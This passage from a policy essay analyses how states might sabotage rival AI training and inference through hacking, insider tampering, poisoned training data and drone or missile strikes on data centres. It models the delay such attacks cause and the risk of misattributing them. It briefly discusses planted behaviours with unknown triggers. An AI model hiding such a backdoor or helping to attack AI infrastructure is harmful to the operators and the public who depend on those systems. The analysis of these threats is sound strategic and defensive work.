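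The sum claimed in court does not measure the actual damage. The case is also weak evidence about how well sabotage can be hidden, because the press reports do not say how long the interference went unnoticed. It does suggest that someone junior could disrupt training at a leading AI company and that the company could identify a culprit within months, though a trained government agent might have been more careful.

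### What late discovery costs

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour. A crash just before the next save destroys an hour's work on every chip:

20,000 chips × 1 hour = 20,000 chip-hours

Now suppose that someone corrupts the run instead, and the company finds out ten days later. Everything since the tampering began is suspect:

20,000 chips × 24 hours × 10 days = 4,800,000 chip-hours

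At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the crash costs at most $40,000 and the corruption costs $9.6 million, 240 times that maximum.

The second figure assumes the company knows when the tampering began and still has a checkpoint from just before it. Checkpoints can take up terabytes, so a company may not keep them all. If it had deleted every checkpoint more than two days old, it would have no clean one left and would have to restart the run from the beginning. It may also have to leave the cluster idle while it investigates. The table shows how the bill could grow for a run planned to last 90 days.

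| What happens | Chip-hours lost | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Crash just before the next checkpoint | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Corruption found after ten days | 4.8 million | $9.6 million |
| The same, plus a week with the cluster idle | 8.16 million | $16.3 million |
| Corruption found at the end, and the whole run repeated | 43.2 million | $86.4 million |

The company also has to decide whether to trust the model. Tests can reveal that it has become bad at arithmetic, but they cannot rule out a planted behaviour if nobody knows the trigger. Suppose the company has finished the run and thinks there is a 5% chance that something harmful remains. Repeating the run for $86.4 million would be worthwhile only if the expected harm were greater, which means the harm itself would have to exceed:

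$86.4 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.73 billion

A company selling a chatbot might reasonably risk using a model that may have been corrupted. A government that wanted the model for military planning might not, and could lose months waiting for a replacement. An attacker might cause this delay without corrupting anything, because a company that found an intruder had been able to change the training data or the weights would have to work out whether the intruder had done so.

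## Can a cyber operation shut down a cluster or its services?

A saboteur who doesn't mind being noticed can try to shut a cluster down rather than subtly corrupt its work. Judging by attacks on other kinds of system, capable hackers could probably keep one offline for hours or days, or for weeks if they erased enough data. No state is publicly known to have done this to a large AI cluster. Drones and missiles caused the data centre outages of 2026 that lasted for months.

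### What a cluster needs to keep running

A cluster stops as soon as its chips lose power. Data centres normally have batteries that last for minutes, and generators that then run as long as they have fuel. A company may spend less on backup power for training than for customer services, because a short interruption delays a training run only a little. When power returns, engineers still have to restart thousands of machines, a few of which will have broken.

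A cooling failure takes slightly longer to stop the work. Suppose a rack of servers draws 100 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water. Warming that much water by one degree Celsius takes about 420 kilojoules, so if the loop can no longer get rid of its heat, the water warms by a degree every:

420 kJ ÷ 100 kW = 4.2 seconds

The water would be 30 degrees hotter after about two minutes. Many real systems hold more water than this, which gives the operators longer to react. If the chips' protective cut-offs work, the outage should end soon after the cooling comes back.

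Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, thinks people overlook building control systems. Someone who compromised them "could essentially shut down all those computers", he told Bloomberg Government for *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Ferrante now heads a consultancy's cybersecurity practice, so he has an interest in emphasising the threat, but the cooling arithmetic supports his claim. Staff who can switch to manual control may get a site running again within hours. Recovery takes far longer if equipment has been ruined, and safety systems can add to the damage, as water from fire suppression did at Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

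Management software assigns chips to jobs, starts and stops machines, and checks who may log in. If it crashes, running jobs may continue, but the operators can't start new ones or replace a machine that fails. A large training run wouldn't last long, since a piece of hardware fails every few hours. If an attacker erases the management software, the operators have to check that the backups weren't compromised too, then rebuild from them.

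A training run halts if the cables between its chips stop working, but it might continue for some time without an internet connection. An inference service can't serve its customers without that connection, even if its chips still work.

### Training stops at once, while services run short

A training run can resume from its last checkpoint even if an attack destroys the building, as long as the company keeps copies at another site. But the company also needs a cluster to resume on, and few are big enough for a frontier run.

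Meta finished Llama 3 despite hundreds of interruptions, so Bloomberg Government goes too far in warning that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training. The warning would be fair for an attack that destroyed the checkpoints or made the cluster unavailable for weeks.

Customers notice an inference outage immediately, and how well the operator can move them to other sites depends on spare capacity. Imagine a company with six equal sites that plans for the loss of one. It can let demand rise to five sites' worth of computing. If it then loses more than it planned for, the share of demand it can still meet is:

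- two sites lost: 4 ÷ 5 = 80%
- three sites lost: 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

To survive the loss of three sites without cutting anyone off, the company would have to leave half its capacity unused in normal times, which is difficult when AI chips are so scarce. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, says in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realise how short of inference capacity the industry is. Bloomberg Government reports that companies have also had few real chances to practise switching between sites.

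In an emergency, an AI company can also pause training and use its training chips to serve customers. An attack on inference could therefore slow training even if it did not reach the training cluster.

### What hackers have managed so far

The details of the best-known attack on an AI service remain unclear. On 27 January 2025, just after its app topped Apple's download chart in the United States, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. Over the following days, Chinese security researchers described distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with junk traffic from many hijacked machines.

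Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Chinese media pointed to American internet addresses, but attackers hijack or rent machines all over the world, so an address is poor evidence of who is using it. DeepSeek's sudden popularity may have caused some of its problems. There is no public sign that the traffic interfered with training, which doesn't run through the public website.

In July 2026 a cyberattack took a British power-generation facility offline for four days. The plant was reportedly small, and the government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to the security company TrendAI in *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*. The shutdown probably wouldn't have affected a data centre connected to the national grid, but one that relied on its own power station, as some planned AI campuses would, could have lost four days of work.

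Press reports differ in how confidently they blame Iran. Townsend's headline, *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026), states the link as fact, while *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (Tahir, 2026) describes hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard as suspects. TrendAI attributes the Iranian connection to a report in The Telegraph and notes that nobody has released technical details. Iran is a plausible culprit, but the public evidence doesn't settle who was responsible.

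The cause of the long outage is also unclear. TrendAI suggests that the operators may have kept the plant closed while they checked their systems, which they could do because the plant was small. In that case, the outage lasted four days partly because the operators were cautious. An AI company might be just as careful with a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars, or much less careful if it was in a race.

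The war between Russia and Ukraine has produced more destructive hacking. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Some 24 million customers lost service, and the company took about eight days to restore everything. Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, and said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. The attribution is fairly strong because investigators had access to the damaged systems and Sandworm had a long record of similar attacks. A year later, Ukraine blamed Russian military intelligence for an attack on its state registers, which took about a month to restore fully.

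Ukraine's military intelligence agency made a similar claim in January 2024, when it said volunteer hackers on its side had destroyed 280 servers and two petabytes of data at Planeta, a Russian centre that processes satellite data. Ukraine's publicly claiming credit leaves little doubt about which side was responsible, but outsiders could not check the damage.

The Kyivstar case is the most useful of these for thinking about AI. The hackers disrupted service by erasing the software that ran the hardware, without needing to damage the hardware itself. They needed at least seven months' access to cause about eight days of disruption. A government that wanted to respond quickly to a rival's training run would need its hackers to have access long before the crisis.

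### How far one software fault can spread

On 20 October 2025, an accidental software failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, caused serious damage without an attacker. AWS used automatic software to track the internet addresses of its services. Two copies of that software interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database blank, so programs that needed the database could no longer find it.

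The fault was in a single AWS region, in northern Virginia, but it disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, the AI search service Perplexity and several British banks because they relied on that region, sometimes through another company's product.

Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but AWS needed about 12 more to return to normal. Other systems had backlogs or no longer had accurate records of which machines were available, so customers had trouble starting new servers for much of the day. Most servers already running kept running. A training run in that region might have continued until one of its machines broke and the operators couldn't get a replacement.

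An attacker who controlled software like this could presumably prolong an outage by interfering with repairs. But AWS's own software caused the accident, using access that outsiders don't have. So although the outage is good evidence of how far a failure can spread, it provides almost no evidence of how easily a foreign state could cause one.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Cloud companies protect against local failures by dividing each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networks. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. This protection failed in March 2026 when Iran's drones damaged more than one zone at a time.

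AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, as well as the water damage, at the two sites in the United Arab Emirates and the one in Bahrain. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

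Haranas reports that most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. They could do this because Amazon has dozens of regions around the world, and the war in the Gulf didn't affect regions elsewhere. Similarly, if an AI model's weights were stored in several countries, its owner would lose computing capacity in the Gulf but keep the model.

In October Iran's security chief warned that the region's data centres would be targets again if the fighting resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Emirates are reportedly reviewing their plans for the Stargate campus, so Iran may have delayed a major AI project without hitting it.

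### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September 2026. A strike on 25 September damaged a Kyiv data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, but the company kept all its services running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The next day, a strike forced another company, Cosmonova, to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air.

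On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed one of Datagroup's sites beyond repair. The company again served its customers from elsewhere, The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). A company that can run its services from another location can evidently keep operating after losing a site.

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as taxis, payments and cloud computing. Drones struck three of its six main data centres on 8, 9 and 11 October. Yandex coped fairly well at first. After the first strike it moved work to its other sites, but its network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal and it warned customers they might be unable to set up anything new (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*).

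Yandex used to practise for disasters by shutting down one of its six sites and shifting the load to the rest, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. By the third drone strike, two sites were shut and another was badly damaged. Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode, which one Russian analyst took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity, and the company advised customers to rent servers from its competitors.

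The disruption reached people who may not have known they depended on Yandex. Meduza reported in *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) that it affected an airport in St Petersburg and services that monitor diabetics' blood sugar, and that people in Central Asia couldn't order taxis. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, partly blames the disruption on Russia's rule that companies must store their data in the country. Ukraine, by contrast, had put critical data on servers in allied European countries, where Russian missiles were much less likely to hit them.

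Services recovered much faster than the buildings could be repaired. Yandex said on 10 November that it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the other 3%. Customers with automatic backups switched on lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Full repairs could take up to six months, and the sites that Ukraine hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to the same newspaper's *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

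Both sides continued to attack data centres after the Yandex strikes. Ukraine hit one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte four days later. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* covers a later strike on a site that reportedly holds tax databases. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) gives a count of Russian strikes for October, but it is based on reports from Russia's own defence ministry.

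### None of the targets was a frontier training cluster

The closest known case of an attack disrupting an AI training run involves Yandex. Ukraine struck the data centres that housed the company's three supercomputers, which it used partly for training AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that sanctions will make their Nvidia A100 chips difficult to replace. Yandex has said little about the damage, and the public doesn't know whether a training run was under way, how much of it was lost, or whether the company resumed it elsewhere.

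These data centres were also small by frontier standards. Yandex's largest had a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to the Ukrainian drone maker quoted in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle has more than 16 times that capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back but to have little effect on the global AI race, since Russia was already years behind.

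The cyber cases are even less like an attack on an AI cluster. They involved a chatbot's public website, a small power plant, a mobile operator and government registers. Frontier AI companies can probably rebuild their software faster than a justice ministry can, because they change it all the time. But their newest clusters produce far more heat per rack than the equipment in these cases, so the companies may have less time to react if the cooling malfunctions.

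Failed intrusions rarely make the news, so a list of known attacks makes hacking look more reliable than it is, though companies may hide some successful attacks.

### Hacking compared with drones and missiles

| | Hacking | Drones and missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Any distance, and possibly many sites at once through shared software | Only sites within range, usually one building per strike |
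| Duration in the known cases | Hours to about a month | From little or no interruption, where there were backups, to permanent loss |
| Deniability | Often good | Usually poor: Iran claimed its strikes and Ukraine explained its own as retaliation |
| Repeating the attack | Harder once the victim has found the way in | Possible while weapons last and air defences are weak |

Distance matters most between the United States and China. Ukraine could send drones to Yandex's sites because it was already at war with Russia and the sites were within range. China has no comparable way to hit a data centre in Indiana in peacetime. It could fire long-range missiles, which would probably start a war, or smuggle drones into the United States, as Ukraine did in Russia in 2025 to attack bombers, but either would be far riskier than hacking.

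Hacking may also be the better way to hit inference, which depends on many sites. Ukraine needed three successful strikes in four days to exhaust Yandex's spare capacity. One fault in shared software did comparable, though temporary, damage to AWS's customers in a morning. An AI company that runs its models on several clouds would be harder to stop this way, because the clouds don't share all their software.

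Burning a cluster clearly disrupts it for longer than erasing its software, because the owner can reinstall software but has to wait for new chips. Hackers could narrow this gap by using the building control systems to damage equipment, as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, but there is no publicly known case of this at a large data centre.

A hacker who can't destroy the hardware has to keep coming back. Suppose each successful attack on a cluster causes a four-day outage, like the one at the British power plant, and the attacker wants the cluster out of action for 30 days. That takes eight successes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, the attacker would need on average:

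8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 attempts

Even that is too favourable to the attacker, because the chance of success should fall as the owner investigates each attack and closes the routes it finds. Drone attacks also become less likely to succeed if the victim brings in air defences, but Russia had too few to cover the whole country. Ukraine hit Yandex sites three times in four days, and they were still vulnerable the third time.

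Hackers can keep a second way into a cluster and leave it unused until the owner thinks the attack is over. The owner therefore can't be sure that restoring the service has ended the attack, and may have to choose between restarting quickly and searching everything first.

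## How much delay would an attack buy?

A state that disables its rival's clusters gains only time, because the rival's researchers still know how to build and train the model and can start again. MIRI made this objection to MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence might hinder the most advanced projects for a while but probably wouldn't stop AI progress permanently.

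Delay here means how much later the rival reaches a given level of AI than it would have without the attack. It grows with the amount of work lost and the time needed to restore or replace machines. It shrinks if a government moves the surviving computing power to its leading project, or if researchers find methods that need fewer chips. A long outage can cause only a short delay if the company has another cluster free. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it sets American AI back by at least six months.

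### A model of strikes on AI computing

One detailed estimate comes from a 2026 quantitative model of physical strikes, which doesn't cover hacking. Delaney mentored the model's author.

The author first sets a target, the amount of "effective compute" that superintelligence would require. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips, so a method that halves the chips needed for a task doubles it. The author then forecasts how much computing the United States and China will have, and how fast their methods will improve. Methods depend partly on chips, because researchers need chips for experiments. A simulated strike removes some of the computing, and the delay is the extra time the country takes to reach the target. The author simulates strikes of three sizes:

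| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either large data centres or the factories that make and package advanced chips | Destroying even 90% of current computing changes little. Destroying the factories early causes nearly ten times as much delay at its peak |
| Medium | Both | The peak delay is not much longer, but the strike stays useful later in AI development |
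| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new computing every month | Much more delay than a single strike |

Overall, the author estimates that an attack would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. No strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Even a one-off strike would have to hit dozens of targets in a nuclear-armed country to cause a delay of several years.

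These results depend on debatable assumptions. The three-year limit comes from assuming that AI will greatly speed up its own development near the end, so that the victim needs fewer and fewer chips. If methods improve more slowly, destroying chips could cause a longer delay, though other states would also have less reason to attack. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. If it takes much less than the author's target, the victim might have enough left after the strike.

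The author also assumes that the victim pays for all the data centres it had planned. The author acknowledges that investors and insurers might refuse to back buildings that a foreign state had just shown it could destroy. The government would then have to pay.

### How quickly the chips come back

A simple example shows why new deliveries matter so much. Suppose a country's computing triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If the country had 1 unit on the day of the attack, it would have expected 3^*t* − 1 units of new computing over the next *t* years. If those deliveries arrive as planned, its total is:

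0.1 + (3^*t* − 1) = 3^*t* − 0.9

This gets back to 1 when 3^*t* is 1.9, so the recovery takes:

ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3 = 0.58 years, or about seven months

Now suppose that deliveries shrink in proportion to what survives, perhaps because the owners have lost most of their income or the attack also damaged the factories. The country then has only 0.1 × 3^*t*, and the recovery takes:

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 years

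The difference is even greater if the rival needs more computing than it had on the day of the attack:

| Computing needed (day of the attack = 1) | Delay if deliveries continue | Delay if deliveries shrink to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 25 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 25 months |
| 9 | 1 month | 25 months |

If deliveries continue, the country stays 0.9 units short of its original plan, but that shortfall matters less as the total grows. This is why destroying data centres alone achieves little in the strike model.

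An attacker who wants a lasting delay has to reduce the supply of new chips. If chip factories stopped for a year and then resumed growth where they had left off, the rival would reach every later computing milestone a year late, even with no attack on its data centres. But attacks on supply work best early, before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, when there is less evidence that its AI is dangerous. China would also hurt itself by cutting off chips from Taiwan.

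Better methods shorten the delay. If methods also improve threefold a year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites, effective compute grows ninefold a year. A lasting 90% loss of chips then causes a delay of ln 10 ÷ ln 9, or about 1.05 years, instead of 2.1. This estimate is probably too short, since researchers with a tenth of the chips would find new methods more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides a rough check. It equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years, so losing nine tenths of a country's computing should set it back by about that much.

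### Pooling what survives

The leading AI company has only part of its country's computing, and it uses some of that to serve customers. After an attack, the government could give the company other firms' chips and tell it to use all its computing for research. In the strike model, the company receives 90% of the surviving computing and 90% of whatever the country builds afterwards. This reallocation almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. After some minimal strikes, the company ends up with more computing than it would have had without the attack.

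To see how that could happen, suppose the company owns 25% of the country's AI computing. The strike model assumes that 37% of the leading company's computing serves customers, which leaves 63% for research:

0.25 × 0.63 = about 16% of the country's computing

If a strike destroys half of the country's computing, pooling gives the company 90% of the other half, or 45% of the original total. That is nearly three times what it used for research before. Even if the strike destroys 90%, the company gets 9% of the original total, more than half of what it used for research before. The attacker would have to destroy about 82% of the country's computing to cancel the company's gain from pooling.

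Pooling the surviving chips would be harder in practice than in the strike model, where it can happen in the same month as the attack. The chips would be of different kinds, in different buildings and under contract to customers who would object to losing them. An American president might also have to fight the owners in court.

China might find it easier to move computing after an attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, predicts that China will concentrate its computing in clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. But a country that had already concentrated its computing would have less left to move after an attack, and its biggest cluster would be a more valuable target.

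In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the possibility that China pools its computing and the United States can't. He puts the American advantage at about nine to one. At that ratio, an attacker would have to destroy 89% of American computing to bring it down to China's level, assuming China's computing survived the war.

### What hacking alone could achieve

Hackers usually leave the chips intact, and the outages in known attacks on other systems lasted from hours to about a month. Secretly corrupting a 90-day training run could delay a company by about three months, plus the time spent investigating, if it noticed only at the end. A single successful operation might therefore delay one company by a few days to about four months. A delay of Delaney's six months would probably require several successful operations or serious damage to equipment.

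An attack would usually delay the whole country less than the company it hits. If hackers set the leading American company back by three months and another American company is three weeks behind it, the United States loses only three weeks. The leader can also change. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI dominated the frontier for a time after speeding up in 2024, and Anthropic took over after a similar acceleration in late 2025. To cause a longer national delay, an attacker would have to disrupt several companies at about the same time. A reasonable guess is that one operation would delay the United States by days or weeks, and a successful campaign against several companies would delay it by one to three months.

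The victim's precautions might delay it more than the attacks do. The strike model's author thinks that after a few prominent attacks, large companies might disconnect their most sensitive clusters from the internet, separate their teams and screen employees more carefully. If these precautions slowed research by 10%, the company would lose about 36 days of progress a year.

A bluff could also cause delay. Delaney suggests that China might merely claim to have planted malicious code in American training runs. The American military might then hesitate to use the models for sensitive work, even though training had gone well.

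### Whether a way in works only once

After a visible attack, the target can find and fix the software flaw the hackers used, and may warn other companies. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would be viable, because each side might use up its methods while the other improved its defences. If that happened, a standoff that relied on sabotage would become unstable.

Suppose the first attack costs the victim ten days, and each later one causes only 70% as much delay as the one before. The total is:

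10 + 7 + 4.9 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = about 33 days

The attacker could go on for years without causing much more than a month of delay.

This example underestimates the attacker by assuming they never find a new way in. AI companies constantly change their software, which introduces new flaws. Suppose instead that the attacker finds four new flaws a year, that half of them lead to a successful attack, and that each success delays the rival by ten days. The rival then loses 20 days a year, which slows it by about 5%. At that rate, the attacker would need nine years to cause six months of delay. Similarly, in MIRI's tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

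The argument is weaker for covert attacks. An owner who mistakes sabotage for a bug may never look for how the attacker got in, so the attacker can use the same route again. Fixing software also doesn't stop a disloyal employee.

If a flaw works only once, an attacker has a reason to save it for a crisis and use it against many sites at once. A long period without attacks would then be weak evidence of how much damage a state could do. But waiting is risky, because a routine software update may remove the flaw before the attacker needs it.

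### Spreading a training run over several sites

A company could limit the delay from losing a site by training one model at several sites at once. The difficulty is pooling the results of every step over long-distance links. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each site has to send two bytes for each weight, or two terabytes in all. A link carrying 50 gigabytes a second would need:

2,000 GB ÷ 50 GB per second = 40 seconds

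If each step took ten seconds of computing and the sites exchanged results after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. If the sites exchanged results only once every 100 steps, waiting would add just 4% to the training time. But the copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, so the company might need more steps to get an equally good model.

Some companies have trained models across several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres with very fast connections between them. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of the time, on machines on three continents that exchanged results only occasionally over ordinary internet links. AI companies reveal little about how they train their newest models, so it is unclear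 how well Prime Intellect's approach would work at the frontier.

Delaney suggests that distributed training and hardened underground data centres could help the United States keep going under attack, but notes that computing is currently very centralised and that changing this would take a lot of time and money. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better methods and distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. If so, destroying the largest sites would cause little delay.

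Suppose a company trains on five equal sites and loses one with 60 days of training left. The other four can finish the run in:

60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 days

The attack delays training by 15 days, even if the lost site never reopens. Spreading training across five sites helps more against missiles than against hackers, because the sites have to exchange results and run compatible training software, so a corrupted update from one could spoil the model at all of them.

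### When the lead is only a few months

A delay of weeks matters more in a close race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, while other estimates put it at four to nine. A ten-week delay could erase the shorter lead but would leave the United States ahead if the longer estimates are right. But a state only ten weeks behind also has less reason to fear its rival.

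Retaliation could cancel the gain. If each side delays the other by ten weeks, the gap between them stays the same. China might fare worse because it has much less computing capacity to fall back on.

A short delay would be most valuable just before an intelligence recursion. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, and recursion makes research ten times faster. If the follower can start its own recursion when it reaches the same level, the leader gets seven months' head start, in which it makes 70 months of progress at the old pace. If an attack delays the leader by ten weeks, or 2.3 months, the head start falls to:

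(7 − 2.3) × 10 = 47 months of progress

The follower is still far behind, but ten weeks of delay has removed almost two years of the leader's advantage.

How a state gains time also affects how it can use that time. The strike model's author warns that an attack meant to allow more work on AI safety could lead the victim to move its projects into military facilities and concentrate on weapons. An attacker hoping to negotiate would face a government that trusted it even less. These effects would probably be milder after a brief cyberattack than after a missile strike.

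### Whether a month is worth more than it used to be

The faster AI is progressing, the more progress the victim loses from a month of delay. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives figures for how well OpenAI's models predicted text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. By this measure, a month's delay now means losing about 0.013 of improvement, about seven times as much as before.

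The measure doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. AI was therefore improving much faster before 2026 than the loss suggests, so the overall pace of improvement has risen by less than a factor of seven.

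Part of the acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. If so, the pace could slow again when that backlog runs out. An attack during the catch-up would postpone those gains, but OpenAI would still know how to achieve them.

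Broader measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason before they answer. Nostalgebraist estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at different times. For estimating the value of a month's delay, two is therefore a safer multiplier than seven, though recursive self-improvement could raise it much further.

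Faster AI progress can make a temporary outage more damaging, but not a lasting loss of chips. In the earlier example, effective compute grew ninefold a year and a lasting 90% loss of chips set the victim back 12.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the same loss would set the victim back only 6.3 months. Twice as much progress would happen in each of those months, so the total progress lost would be the same. When a cyberattack closes a cluster for ten days, the length of the outage depends on how long repairs take. If AI progress doubled in speed, the victim would lose twice as much progress in those ten days, unless AI also made the repairs faster.

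## Could governments spot the danger, name the attacker and contain the crisis?

An attack that delays its victim by only a few weeks could still start a war if the attacker misjudged what its rival was building, or if the victim blamed the wrong country. Governments can count large clusters from space, and they usually work out who hacked them. So far, they have also kept cyberattacks from turning into wars. But formally naming a culprit has often taken months, and nobody knows whether states would show the same restraint after an attack on something they considered essential to their survival.

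### Knowing when a rival is close

During the Cold War, a superpower could count its rival's missiles. Sarah Kreps points out, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI offers few such visible signs because most progress lies in data, private code and private clusters. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before AGI. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

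Kreps therefore argues that fast, open progress could be safer than slow, secretive progress. Rivals could track each other's progress through published test results, cluster sizes and electricity use. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, and a race gives both sides reasons to hide what they have. Openness would prevent some attacks based on false alarms, but it could also confirm to a frightened government that it really was about to lose.

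Voluntary disclosure is also easy to stop. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which gave outsiders a rare look at progress inside a laboratory. A company could withhold such figures just when a rival most wanted them, and a secret government project would never publish any.

Since AI may take over research bit by bit, a foreign government would be estimating a quantity rather than watching for an event. Suppose it will attack if AI does 90% of the research at a rival's leading laboratory. The true figure is 80%, and the government's monthly estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of ten percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate reaches 90% in about 16% of months. If the errors in different months are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

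1 − 0.84^12 = about 88%

A careful government would average its estimates instead of acting on the highest one. Averaging wouldn't help if an informer exaggerated every month. If inspectors reduced the typical error to three points, the chance of a false alarm over the year would fall to about half a percent.

Intelligence agencies have badly underestimated and badly overestimated other states' progress on weapons that were much easier to understand than AI. In September 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly because its agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

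### Exact red lines and vague ones

MAIM's proponents think a loosely defined red line is good enough to begin with. The case for an exact one is that a rival's government would know where to stop and could give its companies clear orders. Other countries could judge whether an attack was justified, and the threatening government would find it harder to move the line in a panic. Kreps lists uncertainty about rivals' red lines among the things that destabilise relations between great powers.

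But a rival that knows exactly where the line is can go right up to it, or comply only formally. If the line is AI systems doing research without people, a laboratory could keep one employee to approve whatever the systems propose. A vague line might make a cautious rival stop well short of it. It also spares the government that drew it from choosing between attacking over a minor breach and looking weak.

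AI companies could gradually cross a vague line without their government noticing. An exact line helps only if outsiders can see when someone crosses it. This favours limits on things like cluster size, even though size is a cruder measure of danger than what the cluster is doing. A government could also state exactly where the line is without specifying how it would respond. Its rival would then know where to stop, and the government would not have committed itself to an attack.

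### Telling sabotage from a fault

When a training run fails for no obvious reason, its owner has to decide whether to look for a bug or a spy. Suppose that 1% of unexplained failures are sabotage. A test catches 80% of sabotage, but it also flags 5% of ordinary faults. In 10,000 unexplained failures, there would be:

- 100 cases of sabotage, of which the test flags 80
- 9,900 ordinary faults, of which the test flags 495.

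The chance that a flagged failure is sabotage is therefore:

80 ÷ (80 + 495) = about 14%

Although the test sounds fairly good, six out of seven flags are false alarms because ordinary faults are much more common than attacks. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a 90-day run would have about 700 unexpected interruptions. If a tenth of them remained unexplained, the test would raise three or four false alarms even if nobody had attacked the cluster.

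A second test of the same quality would help a lot. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 64 of the 80 remaining cases of sabotage and about 25 of the 495 faults, so a failure flagged by both tests would be sabotage about 72% of the time. In practice, a strange enough fault might trigger both tests.

The answer also depends on how common sabotage is. If a crisis raised sabotage from 1% to 10% of unexplained failures, the chance that a single flag meant sabotage would rise from 14% to 64%. A government might assume such an increase just because relations were tense. If it were wrong, it would treat a 14% chance as a probable attack and might retaliate over a chip that had failed on its own.

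Proving that sabotage occurred doesn't establish who did it. If investigators are 72% sure that there was an attack, and 80% sure which state carried it out if there was one, the chance that they are right about both is about 58%.

### How long it takes to name a culprit

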